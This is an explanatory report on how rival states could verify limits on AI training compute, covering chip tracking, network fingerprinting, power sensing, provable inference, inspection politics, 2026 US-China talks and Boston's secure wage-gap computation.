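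Even a perfect match shows only that the declared job took place. Ruling out other jobs requires the declared ones to account for all of the chips' time. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 97% of that, about 2.2 million chip-hours remain, which at 40% utilisation is enough for 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Those hours may have gone to a secret training run, or the chips may have been idle or under repair. In Dean and Larsen's invented company disclosure, 7% of the compute sat idle.

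A joint data centre could in principle also compare the two states' committed totals with a shared cap. The main proposals don't require this comparison, because they limit single training runs or each state separately.

### Access in place of technology

Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They sort methods by what the states want to establish: where the chips are, whether known chips are being kept out of large training runs, and whether a safety test examined the right model.

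Inspectors could start verifying where chips are immediately, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, they might verify a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This reveals less than a visit does, but anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can have a different machine reply in its place.

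Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips and their supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor, instead of searching for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

For the training runs themselves, they consider limits on the connections between groups of chips especially promising. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely inside the group but have only a very slow link to the outside. Such a link can easily carry text, but training a large model across several groups requires them to exchange gradients, the corrections that each group calculates for the model's weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one full set of gradients in 16-bit numbers is a terabyte, which would take more than eleven days to send at one megabyte per second. Developers can compress gradients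 or exchange them less often, so the link would have to be slow enough to prevent large training runs even with these techniques. The inspectors would never need to see any code. However, the method would not limit research on small models or the use of AI agents to do research, since both can run inside a group.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research first.

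### Two draft agreements

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks). MIRI has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models (fine-tuning) above 10²³ FLOP.

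These limits are very low. The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s would use about 31 times the compute that the training limit allows. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the limit in 29 days, and a hundred in under ten months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch far smaller clusters than Baker and colleagues consider, since their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 3% of chip-hours left unexplained in the example above would be enough for three runs at MIRI's limit. Like any per-run threshold, the limit does not cap the total compute used across runs.

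MIRI's researchers believe the treaty would be technically sound if states adopted it today. They accept that it would give up America's lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, each country would regulate its own companies, and every member could verify what the others were doing. They estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. A news digest, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives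 one to two years for developing the verification technology and about ten years before states could build up compute that nobody can track.

Companies would publish their research so that none could hide a dangerous breakthrough. The plan would also put each side's newest computers on territory the other side can reach, so a state that broke the agreement would risk losing them.

According to the digest, Plan A would bring about 98.5% of AI chips into audited sites. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Whether 99% is enough depends on the limit. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had more than 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1% was over 120,000. A covert project with all of that 1% could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for roughly 1,500 training runs at MIRI's limit.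 That would be a disaster under MIRI's treaty but tolerable under Plan A while the declared projects keep advancing, because a project with 1% of the world's compute should fall far behind them.

That argument gets weaker during a pause, and Plan A includes one in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as human geniuses. If the declared projects stop advancing while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a project with a hundredth of their compute catches up in a little over four years. A pause that also restrained work on algorithms would delay this.

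| Proposal | What it limits | What the other side learns | What has to be built | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Depends on the rule: a run, a model or its use | Whether the declarations are true and complete | Secure chips, network taps, sensors, trusted clusters | No estimate in years |
| Harack and colleagues | Each state's data-centre computing | Results of checks, and which sites have devices | Verification hardware and a joint data centre | About five years of serious effort |
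| Scher and Thiergart | Each training run | Number and location of chips, and more if inspectors get wide access | Cameras first, then secure processors and a joint data centre | Inspections now, most technology in years |
| MIRI's draft | Each run: 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for fine-tuning | Where chips are and how states use them | A system for tracking and monitoring chips | Could start now |
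| Plan A | Each country's companies, through its own regulator | Compute at audited sites, and published research | Monitoring devices for nearly all large data centres | One to two years |

### What access gives away

The main objection to all these plans predates AI. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state that opens its facilities enough to prove its compliance also reveals its vulnerabilities to its rival. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

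The 1963 dispute over nuclear tests shows how hard it can be to agree on how much access to allow. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites, while Moscow worried about spies. If the instruments had left 50 tremors a year unexplained, the three inspections Moscow offered would have covered 6% of them, and the seven Washington wanted would have covered 14%. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious cases, but neither number would have brought them close to certainty. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

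Some of the doubt had a real basis, since a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban emphasised when this would work best, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be to do. Daley expects the same argument about AI, with opponents presenting every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

Daley applies the objection to an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Missile silos are fairly easy to verify because they are big and fixed and have one purpose. A fermenter is much harder to verify, since it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of AI chips is somewhere in between. It is a large industrial site that draws a lot of power, but it may do both commercial work and intelligence analysis in a single day. An inspector checking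 whether a training run stayed under the limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are.

He thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because AI that finds violations in the data can also find secrets in it.

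### How far confidential checks help

The joint data centre answers part of this objection. If it works as intended, American officials never see Chinese weights, code or training data, and learn only whether the declared run was genuine. This is a large improvement on sending engineers to read the logs. But if China must declare each large run, the dates of these declarations still show how often its developers train a new model. Daley also warns that a state has to consider what its rival might later infer from stored data with better AI. One annual report on whether all runs complied would reveal much less, but a violation could then go unnoticed for months.

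Confidential checks do very little to hide where the chips are, because someone has to install the devices and check that nobody has moved or bypassed them. This may not matter much for the largest data centres, which are visible to satellites anyway, but it matters more for smaller sites and underground ones. Chips that report only a rough location would help, once their keys are secure enough.

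Military compute is the hardest case. A state could ask to exempt it, but exempting 5% of its chips would create a gap five times as large as the 1% that Plan A leaves out. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover even very sensitive uses and think their scheme could do so. They may be right about the mathematics and the hardware, but the scheme still requires an army to allow devices that a rival helped design into the buildings where it plans for war.

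The devices are also a reason for mistrust, whichever side builds them. Baker and colleagues want open designs that both sides can examine and a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design, but they say this still needs research. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem with their measuring equipment. A single hidden flaw in the joint data centre could expose samples of both countries' most valuable models.

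Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, rejects Plan A's description of its verification as "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. This is correct but matters less than Friedman suggests, since a good scheme can let a state trust a device its own engineers have taken apart instead of a rival's word. Friedman's other objection is harder to answer. Monitoring can reveal a violation, but it gives neither state a reason to stay in an agreement as technology and power shift. Daley similarly notes that a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to join.

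### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Finding an undeclared data centre depends on intelligence gathering, chip tracking and people who disclose it. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. The calculation assumes each person decides independently, which is unlikely when the security services have picked the staff for loyalty. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the outcome depends heavily on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. AI agents may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

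A tip is of little use unless someone can follow it up, for example through a challenge inspection, in which one state names a suspicious site and demands to see it at short notice. Daley would let a joint technical body request limited access when the evidence points to a violation. Any such right raises the same question as in 1963, which is how many inspections to allow. A handful a year might not be enough, but without a cap, states could use the inspections to spy as much as they liked.

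AI also leaves inspectors less time than nuclear testing did. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about three days. If negotiating access takes two weeks, the inspectors will arrive after the developers have trained the model and copied it elsewhere. Larger runs take longer, so a higher limit is easier to enforce through negotiated inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests keeping inspectors permanently on site, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. This would eliminate the delay at known sites, but it would require the most intrusive access of all.

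Daley would like both countries to start testing equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of development and testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

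### The talks in late 2026

The two governments are talking about AI, but apparently not about limits on compute. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The next round of talks was due in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit.

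On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global regulation.

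Bessent said after the meeting that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which is the most specific result so far (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, and Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of work.

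Observers disagree about whether the talks should aim for limits at all. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. It also cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who hopes for a mechanism to manage crises.

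The dispute over chips is making a future inventory harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy under licence because it is trying to build its own. The more chips China makes for itself, the less an inspector can learn from the sales records of Nvidia and its suppliers, and the more any inventory will depend on access to Chinese chip factories. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

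## Measuring what chips do from outside

An inventory of chips shows how much computing a state or company could do, but not how much it did or for what purpose. Finding that out requires readings from machines that the data centre's operator owns and its staff maintain. Electricity companies solved an easier version of this problem long ago by reading a sealed meter on the cable into each house instead of asking households how much power they used. Regulators who put meters in smokestacks follow the same principle.

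A data centre is harder to meter because the verifier wants to know what kind of work the chips did as well as how much, and neither side trusts the other's equipment. Engineers have proposed counters inside the chips, recorders on the network cables, sensors on the power supply, and checks that repeat or prove a sample of the work.

### Usage records signed by the chip

The most direct approach is to have each chip count its own operations. Once an hour, the chip would write a record containing its serial number, the time, the count and a fingerprint of its previous record, and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The operator couldn't alter the count afterwards, because the signature would no longer match, and couldn't delete a record unnoticed, because the next record would contain its fingerprint. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips would generate 21.6 million records,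 one per chip per hour. A chip could also sign a commitment to its count instead of the count itself, so that individual readings stay private until someone adds them up cryptographically.

A simpler kind of attestation is already in commercial use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that it shows a computation ran in an environment whose software the hardware has measured, which is different from proving the computation itself. For example, Google's Private AI Compute service gives a server the credentials for its work only after the server's attestation matches Google's reference values. Google wants that check to succeed because it protects Google's own service, whereas a treaty would use attestation against the machine's owner. An owner with the chip in a laboratory and enough time may be able to extract the key or falsify the count.

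The other weak point is the factory, where someone could sabotage the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check that a chip contains only its agreed design. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch this kind of sabotage once the chip is in service.

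Two companies under one legal system could probably accept these weaknesses, because tampering would be an offence and several employees would know about it. However, Google designs its own AI chips, so it would be certifying its own readings. Rival states lack the protection of a shared legal system. New counters also would not cover the chips already running.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

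Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues try to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Their Secure Gateway Device, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, is so far only a design. It would sit on every cable between a cluster and the outside world and would not observe the chips. They reason that a secret training run is of little use if the finished model can't leave the building undetected.

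The device computes a hash of each group of packets (the small parcels in which networks carry data). A hash is a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. Only the hashes go to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a secure facility. The facility checks that the data gives the same hash and that a declared job produces that data. The operator can't substitute more innocent-looking data at that stage, because the hash would be different.

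As with the random samples of projects and training hours, the number of checks needed depends on how much cheating the parties want to catch, and hardly at all on how much traffic the site handles. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand.

The two sides may not trust the processor that computes the hashes. China will suspect that one built by the United States sends out more than hashes, and the United States will suspect that the hashes from a Chinese one are false. Cankaya and colleagues address this with passive optical splitters, pieces of glass fibre that send part of the light in a cable down a second cable. A splitter has no software to attack, and both sides can inspect it. The operator uses one splitter to receive a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, recomputes the hashes on its own machine,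 and confirms that nothing else is leaving. The verifier uses another to check that the operator's equipment has not altered the hashes on the way, so each side relies only on its own processors and the splitters.

The device also has to use random numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet where an operator could hide a message. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side commits to a number and then reveals it, and the device combines the two, writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ. If one side picks 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is random.

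The costs look modest. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. Storage is the largest cost that grows with the size of the site. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips produces 2,000 tokens per second on each chip and sends about 200 bytes per token, or about 7 petabytes a day before compression. They consider the cost of storing this data a negligible fraction of the data centre's cost. However, nobody has tested the complete device. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built the individual components at full speed.

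An operator could still leak information through a model's answers, because those answers are not perfectly predictable. For the cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this leak to shrink as developers learn to make answers exactly reproducible.

A more important gap for a limit on research is that an experiment's result may be very short, for example that training recipe A works better than recipe B. An operator who ran a thousand secret experiments would need to get only a few lines of text out of the building. The gateway therefore suits a limit on large trained models much better than it suits Dean and Larsen's cap on research compute. It also requires that no other cable or transmitter connect the cluster to the outside, which only guards and inspections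 can ensure.

### Sensing power and current

During training, all the chips compute at once, pause to exchange their results, and start again, usually about once a second, and the power they draw rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer customers' questions don't share a cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. A power meter on the main cable into a data centre can detect the difference without access to the computers.

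Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). The beat drifts as machines slow down or warm up, so the researchers adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to track a faint, drifting tone. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

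Training could sometimes be hidden from the meter, but even the most successful method found failed in at least 87% of runs monitored for a whole day. In small-scale tests, that method also multiplied the compute needed to train an equally good model by roughly two to more than three. This helps under a compute limit, because an operator who needs twice as much compute for a secret run gets half as much from the chips it hides. But the meter detects training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off. No one has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

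A sensor closer to the chip gets a clearer signal. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current, using a coil that senses current from outside the wire. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the readings from permitted work (inference and idle time). The model flags anything that doesn't look like permitted work, so the verifier doesn't need examples of cheating or have to predict how an operator might cheat.

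The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At one false alarm per chip per working day, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or roughly three every second, and no inspector could follow them up. The rate is also very uncertain because it rests on a single observed alarm. The usual 95% range for one observed event would put the site's total between about 300 and 63,000 an hour.

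Combining sensors would greatly reduce false alarms. A large training run occupies every chip in a server, so the verifier could ignore an alarm unless the sensors on at least three of a server's eight chips triggered within the same ten seconds. If false alarms were independent, the whole site would have about one every five days. They probably aren't independent, since the chips in a server tend to work on the same job, and an unusual but permitted job that sets off one sensor may well set off the other seven. Kimpson tested one chip, so the size of this effect is unknown, though it could determine whether the method works at scale.

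The method also depends on the first recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording is soon noticed because it causes false alarms. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. A corrupt recording is much more dangerous. If it contains prohibited training, the monitor treats training as normal and can miss it later, with no false alarms on permitted work to reveal the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, perhaps on a machine whose software they had loaded themselves. They would also have to repeat it for each type of chip, and probably whenever the operator introduced a very different AI model.

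Power sensors reveal fairly little compared with a log of jobs. They show when a site is busy and when it is training, but not the code or the data. A sensor that sends only alarms would reveal even less. However, a sensor that distinguishes training from inference does not count operations. For a limit on training, it could supply the number of chip-hours spent on training, which the parties could convert into an upper bound on operations by assuming 100% utilisation.

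### Repeating a sample of the work

A verifier can get a much more accurate picture of what the chips did by repeating some of the work. The joint data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would do this for training. Inference is easier to repeat, because each answer takes seconds, while a training run takes months, and the model's weights don't change between answers. The operator seals its record of every request and answer, the verifier picks a few thousand, and a trusted machine runs the declared model on those requests to check whether it gives the same answers.

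The rounding errors that make exact repetition difficult are becoming less of an obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference already gives exactly the same results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They also point to code, released in 2026 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that keeps results identical for a large commercial model even when the grouping changes, supposedly with very little loss of speed. An operator would have to log all these settings, but a verifier could then treat any difference as suspicious instead of having to settle how large a difference to allow.

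Repeating a request takes about as much computation as answering it did the first time, so repeating one in a thousand requests adds about 0.1% to the total. The main drawback is that the machine repeating the work must have the weights, and the operator has to trust that they will never leave it.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptographic proofs remove the need for that trusted machine. In *Anthropic's Progress on provable inference for large language models (2026)*, the company and its academic partners describe proofs that let a provider commit to a model and then show that this model produced a given response. They say the proofs could be used to check compliance with pacing rules. Their prototype, FlashProve, produces zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights.

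The provider first spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which serves for roughly 16 million requests. After each answer, or later in batches, it computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. A single H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds.

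That is much slower than answering without a proof. The overhead was about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving across the test runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load, which Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, rounds to between 70 and 95. The range comes mainly from differences in the speed of ordinary serving, since a busy server handles many requests together and gets more tokens out of each chip. A ratio of 72 implies that ordinary serving produced about 8,000 tokens per second on each chip. Proving every answer would therefore take about 72 extra chips for each chip that serves customers, which no company would accept.

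Still, progress has been fast. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs (2026)* described zero-knowledge approaches as thousands of times slower than normal inference.

Sampling makes the remaining overhead much less important. Suppose the operator seals all its answers and the verifier asks for proofs of 3,200 of them. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens in a little over eight hours. The proofs would take up about 60 gigabytes, and one computer could check them in about 15 hours. That is a trivial amount of computing for a site with 100,000 chips. Neither side would have to trust the other's hardware, and the weights would not have to leave the site.

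FlashProve can't yet do this for the work that matters most. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while an AI agent on a long programming task may read and write hundreds of thousands. It also proves only inference. Training changes the weights at every step, often about once a second, which is too fast for a commitment that takes 39 minutes. A valid proof shows that the committed model gives a certain answer, but the chips could still have done other work that day.

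The software may also not match the mathematics. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean that agreed with the fast one on every test. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, and people still have to compare them by hand. The prover isn't formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't make the verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights into a proof, which is a risk to the operator.

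Researchers are also looking for methods that need less computation but offer less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. Models that behave differently also tend to produce different intermediate values, so a provider that secretly used another model would probably fail the check at one of the revealed values. A single check offers a weaker guarantee than a full proof, but this may be a good trade-off under an agreement that allows thousands of checks.

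### Cankaya's combined system

No single method covers everything, so Cankaya tries to combine them in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The overview addresses the hardest case, in which two rival states each work with all of their companies and have the best hackers in the world. It is a working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya invites engineers and policy experts to find its mistakes.

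The system separates collecting evidence from judging it. Network recorders like the gateway device capture what goes into and comes out of the chips, and send the verifier only hashes. The operator keeps the full records on site. When the verifier challenges a random sample, the operator loads those records into a sealed computing room with no outside connection. Machines there repeat the work and release an answer in a format both states agreed on beforehand, such as "all 3,200 jobs were inference on approved models". Several computers from different suppliers do the same calculation and compare results, so one corrupted machine can't decide the outcome. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical, and FlashProve makes them more practical for inference.

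Other defences cover what the recorders miss. Accounting for the chips' time makes it harder to fit in undeclared work, and wiping their memory removes anything hidden there. Attestation and tamper-evident seals may add protection, but the design never relies on them alone. Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

The random checks are based on the assumption that a state in such an agreement wants to cheat in secret, and gives up if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer from exposure exceeds what it hopes to gain. The checks therefore don't need to be perfect. A state that has to evade them 50 times, with a 5% risk each time, has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. This holds if the risks are independent, but a state that finds one reliable flaw by practising on a copy of the equipment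 may be able to use it 50 times with no more risk than once. Cankaya recognises that attackers can rehearse, but answers that they would have to get through every layer at once.

Ordinary breakdowns weaken the deterrent. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 a day, and each could leave a gap in the records that looks like tampering. A cheating state could blame such gaps on faults, but a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to learn the typical false alarms in advance and agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to determine whether the cause was error or malice. The draft doesn't specify the details, which may be harder to settle than the engineering.

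Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For chips at $30,000 each, 1% leaves $300 per chip for recorders, sensors and sealed rooms. It should also take weeks or months to install, which rules out waiting for new chips. The plan needs cameras, guards and regular inspections, so it still faces the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing vulnerabilities, since a guard who never sees any code may still learn the site's layout.

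### Whether a total is enough

Cankaya argues that verifying only high-level aggregates, such as the total FLOP used to train a model or the fraction of compute that goes to training, is not enough to stop a state from developing or using AI in secret. Cankaya says the system should instead capture evidence that uniquely identifies every piece of AI work on the monitored chips. This objection applies to most of the limits developers have discussed in 2026, including a shared cap and a cap on the share of compute for research.

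The rules Cankaya has in mind would require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, report each model during and after training, obtain approval before using it, and avoid a list of forbidden purposes. A compute total is almost useless for checking whether developers follow these rules. Two training runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP count the same, even if one produces a tutor for schoolchildren and the other a system for breaking into power grids. But if three parties agree only to stay under 100 units, the total is exactly what they need to know, and harmless units count as much as dangerous ones.

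The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Suppose a state has used 60 units and reports 40. If it hands over only that number, the verifier has nothing to examine. But if the 40 is the sum of thousands of sealed job records, each tied to particular chips and hours, the verifier can open a random sample and compare it with the traffic and power readings. To hide 20 units, the state must forge records that match those readings or run the work on chips that aren't monitored. So the verifier probably needs detailed evidence to believe a total, even if the total is all it ever learns.

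A record of every request and job is a complete history of what a company or ministry did with AI, and spies would go to great lengths to steal it. Whether it is worth collecting depends on how much cheating the parties can tolerate. If a 10% error would do no harm, counting chips and metering their power might be enough. If a single secret training run could decide the outcome, as MIRI fears, such coarse figures will not be enough. Cankaya does not settle how much covert computing would matter, and the answer should determine how elaborate the system has to be.

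### Inference only

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui cautioned against another way of simplifying the problem. Inference-only verification aims to establish that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, and would suit a coordinated pause on training. Training verification checks that a training run keeps to agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. It is probably harder but would let some training continue. Lui sees growing interest in working on inference first, as *AI 2040* recommends, and on verified training later.

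Lui warns against devoting all or most of the technical and political effort to inference-only checks. Lui doesn't consider them useless, or propose that researchers address training directly instead.

There are good technical reasons to start with inference. Kimpson's monitor needs recordings only of inference and idle time, FlashProve proves only inference, and repeated answers are quick to check. There is also an economic reason. David (in Somerville, 2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that the tools are not ready, so a pause on training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the data centres reopen to serve customers.

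But a state may be willing to limit training without stopping it, and inference-only checks would be no use in a deal with that state. Inference also contributes to AI progress by generating training data and running AI agents that do research. A developer whose chips ran only approved models for a year could pass every check and still be well ahead when the pause ended.

Inference-only checks could still help verify a limit that allows some training. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips puts 90,000 of them under such checks and reserves the other 10,000 for training. If the checks work, the 10,000 chips set a ceiling on its training compute, and no one has to look inside the training runs. For H100s at 16-bit precision, that ceiling is about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. Several developers could commit to such ceilings and compare their sum with a shared cap. The drawback is that the ceilings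 are calculated at 100% utilisation, so a developer that achieves 40% would have two and a half times its actual training compute counted against the cap.

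## Adding up private figures: the Boston wage study and the mathematics behind it

If several developers had each proved a ceiling on their training compute, they would still have to add the ceilings together without showing them to one another. Since 2015, employers in Boston have done much the same with their payrolls, using secure multiparty computation to let the city measure its wage gap without any employer disclosing what it pays.

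### Payrolls behind random numbers

In 2013 the mayor of Boston set up a taskforce on women at work, which led to the Boston Women's Workforce Council a year later. Employers that signed the council's 100% Talent Compact promised to contribute pay data so that it could measure the gender pay gap. *Web-based Multi-Party Computation with Application to Anonymous Aggregate Compensation Analytics* (Bestavros, 2016) lists 50 early signatories, including the arms manufacturer Raytheon, the insurer MassMutual, Boston Children's Hospital, a bagel shop and a nursery school.

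The project soon stalled. Employers feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared their payrolls, and the outside bodies that might have held the data feared lawsuits (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, *PETs in Practice*, 2024). Researchers at Boston University then proposed a method under which nobody would hold the data.

*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes how the study works. Each employer opens a web page and fills in a spreadsheet with its total pay by gender, ethnicity and type of job. The browser adds a random number, called a mask, to each total. It sends the university's server the masked total and a copy of the mask, encrypted so that only the council can read it. The server adds up the masked totals and the council adds up the masks. Subtracting the second sum from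 the first gives the true sum. The university can't read the masks, and the council never sees a single employer's masked total, so neither can work out anyone's payroll unless they collude.

About 40 employers took part in the first collection, in 2015. The Boston Women’s Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* gives the size of the later ones:

| Report | Employers | Employees | Annual pay |
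|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 | $11 billion |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 | $15 billion |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 | $12.2 billion |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 | $17.4 billion |

The 2016 report found that women in greater Boston earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Brown in *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. In the following year's figures, white women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, Asian women 71, black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues note in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that this gap was larger than the federal government's estimate. By 2023 the gap in base pay had narrowed from 30 cents to 21, but the gap was still 30 cents when the council included performance pay (Wojtanik (2023), in *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*).

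The 2017 data covered about 16% of the area's workforce. That is enough to estimate a wage gap, since a sample can give a good estimate of a ratio, but not to verify a cap. If the accounts covered only a sixth of the chips, developers could use the other five-sixths to exceed the cap undetected. Membership also changes between rounds. Average pay in the council's figures rose from about $87,000 in the 2019 report to $112,000 in the 2021 report. Pay rises alone can't explain such a fast increase, so employers had probably joined or left.

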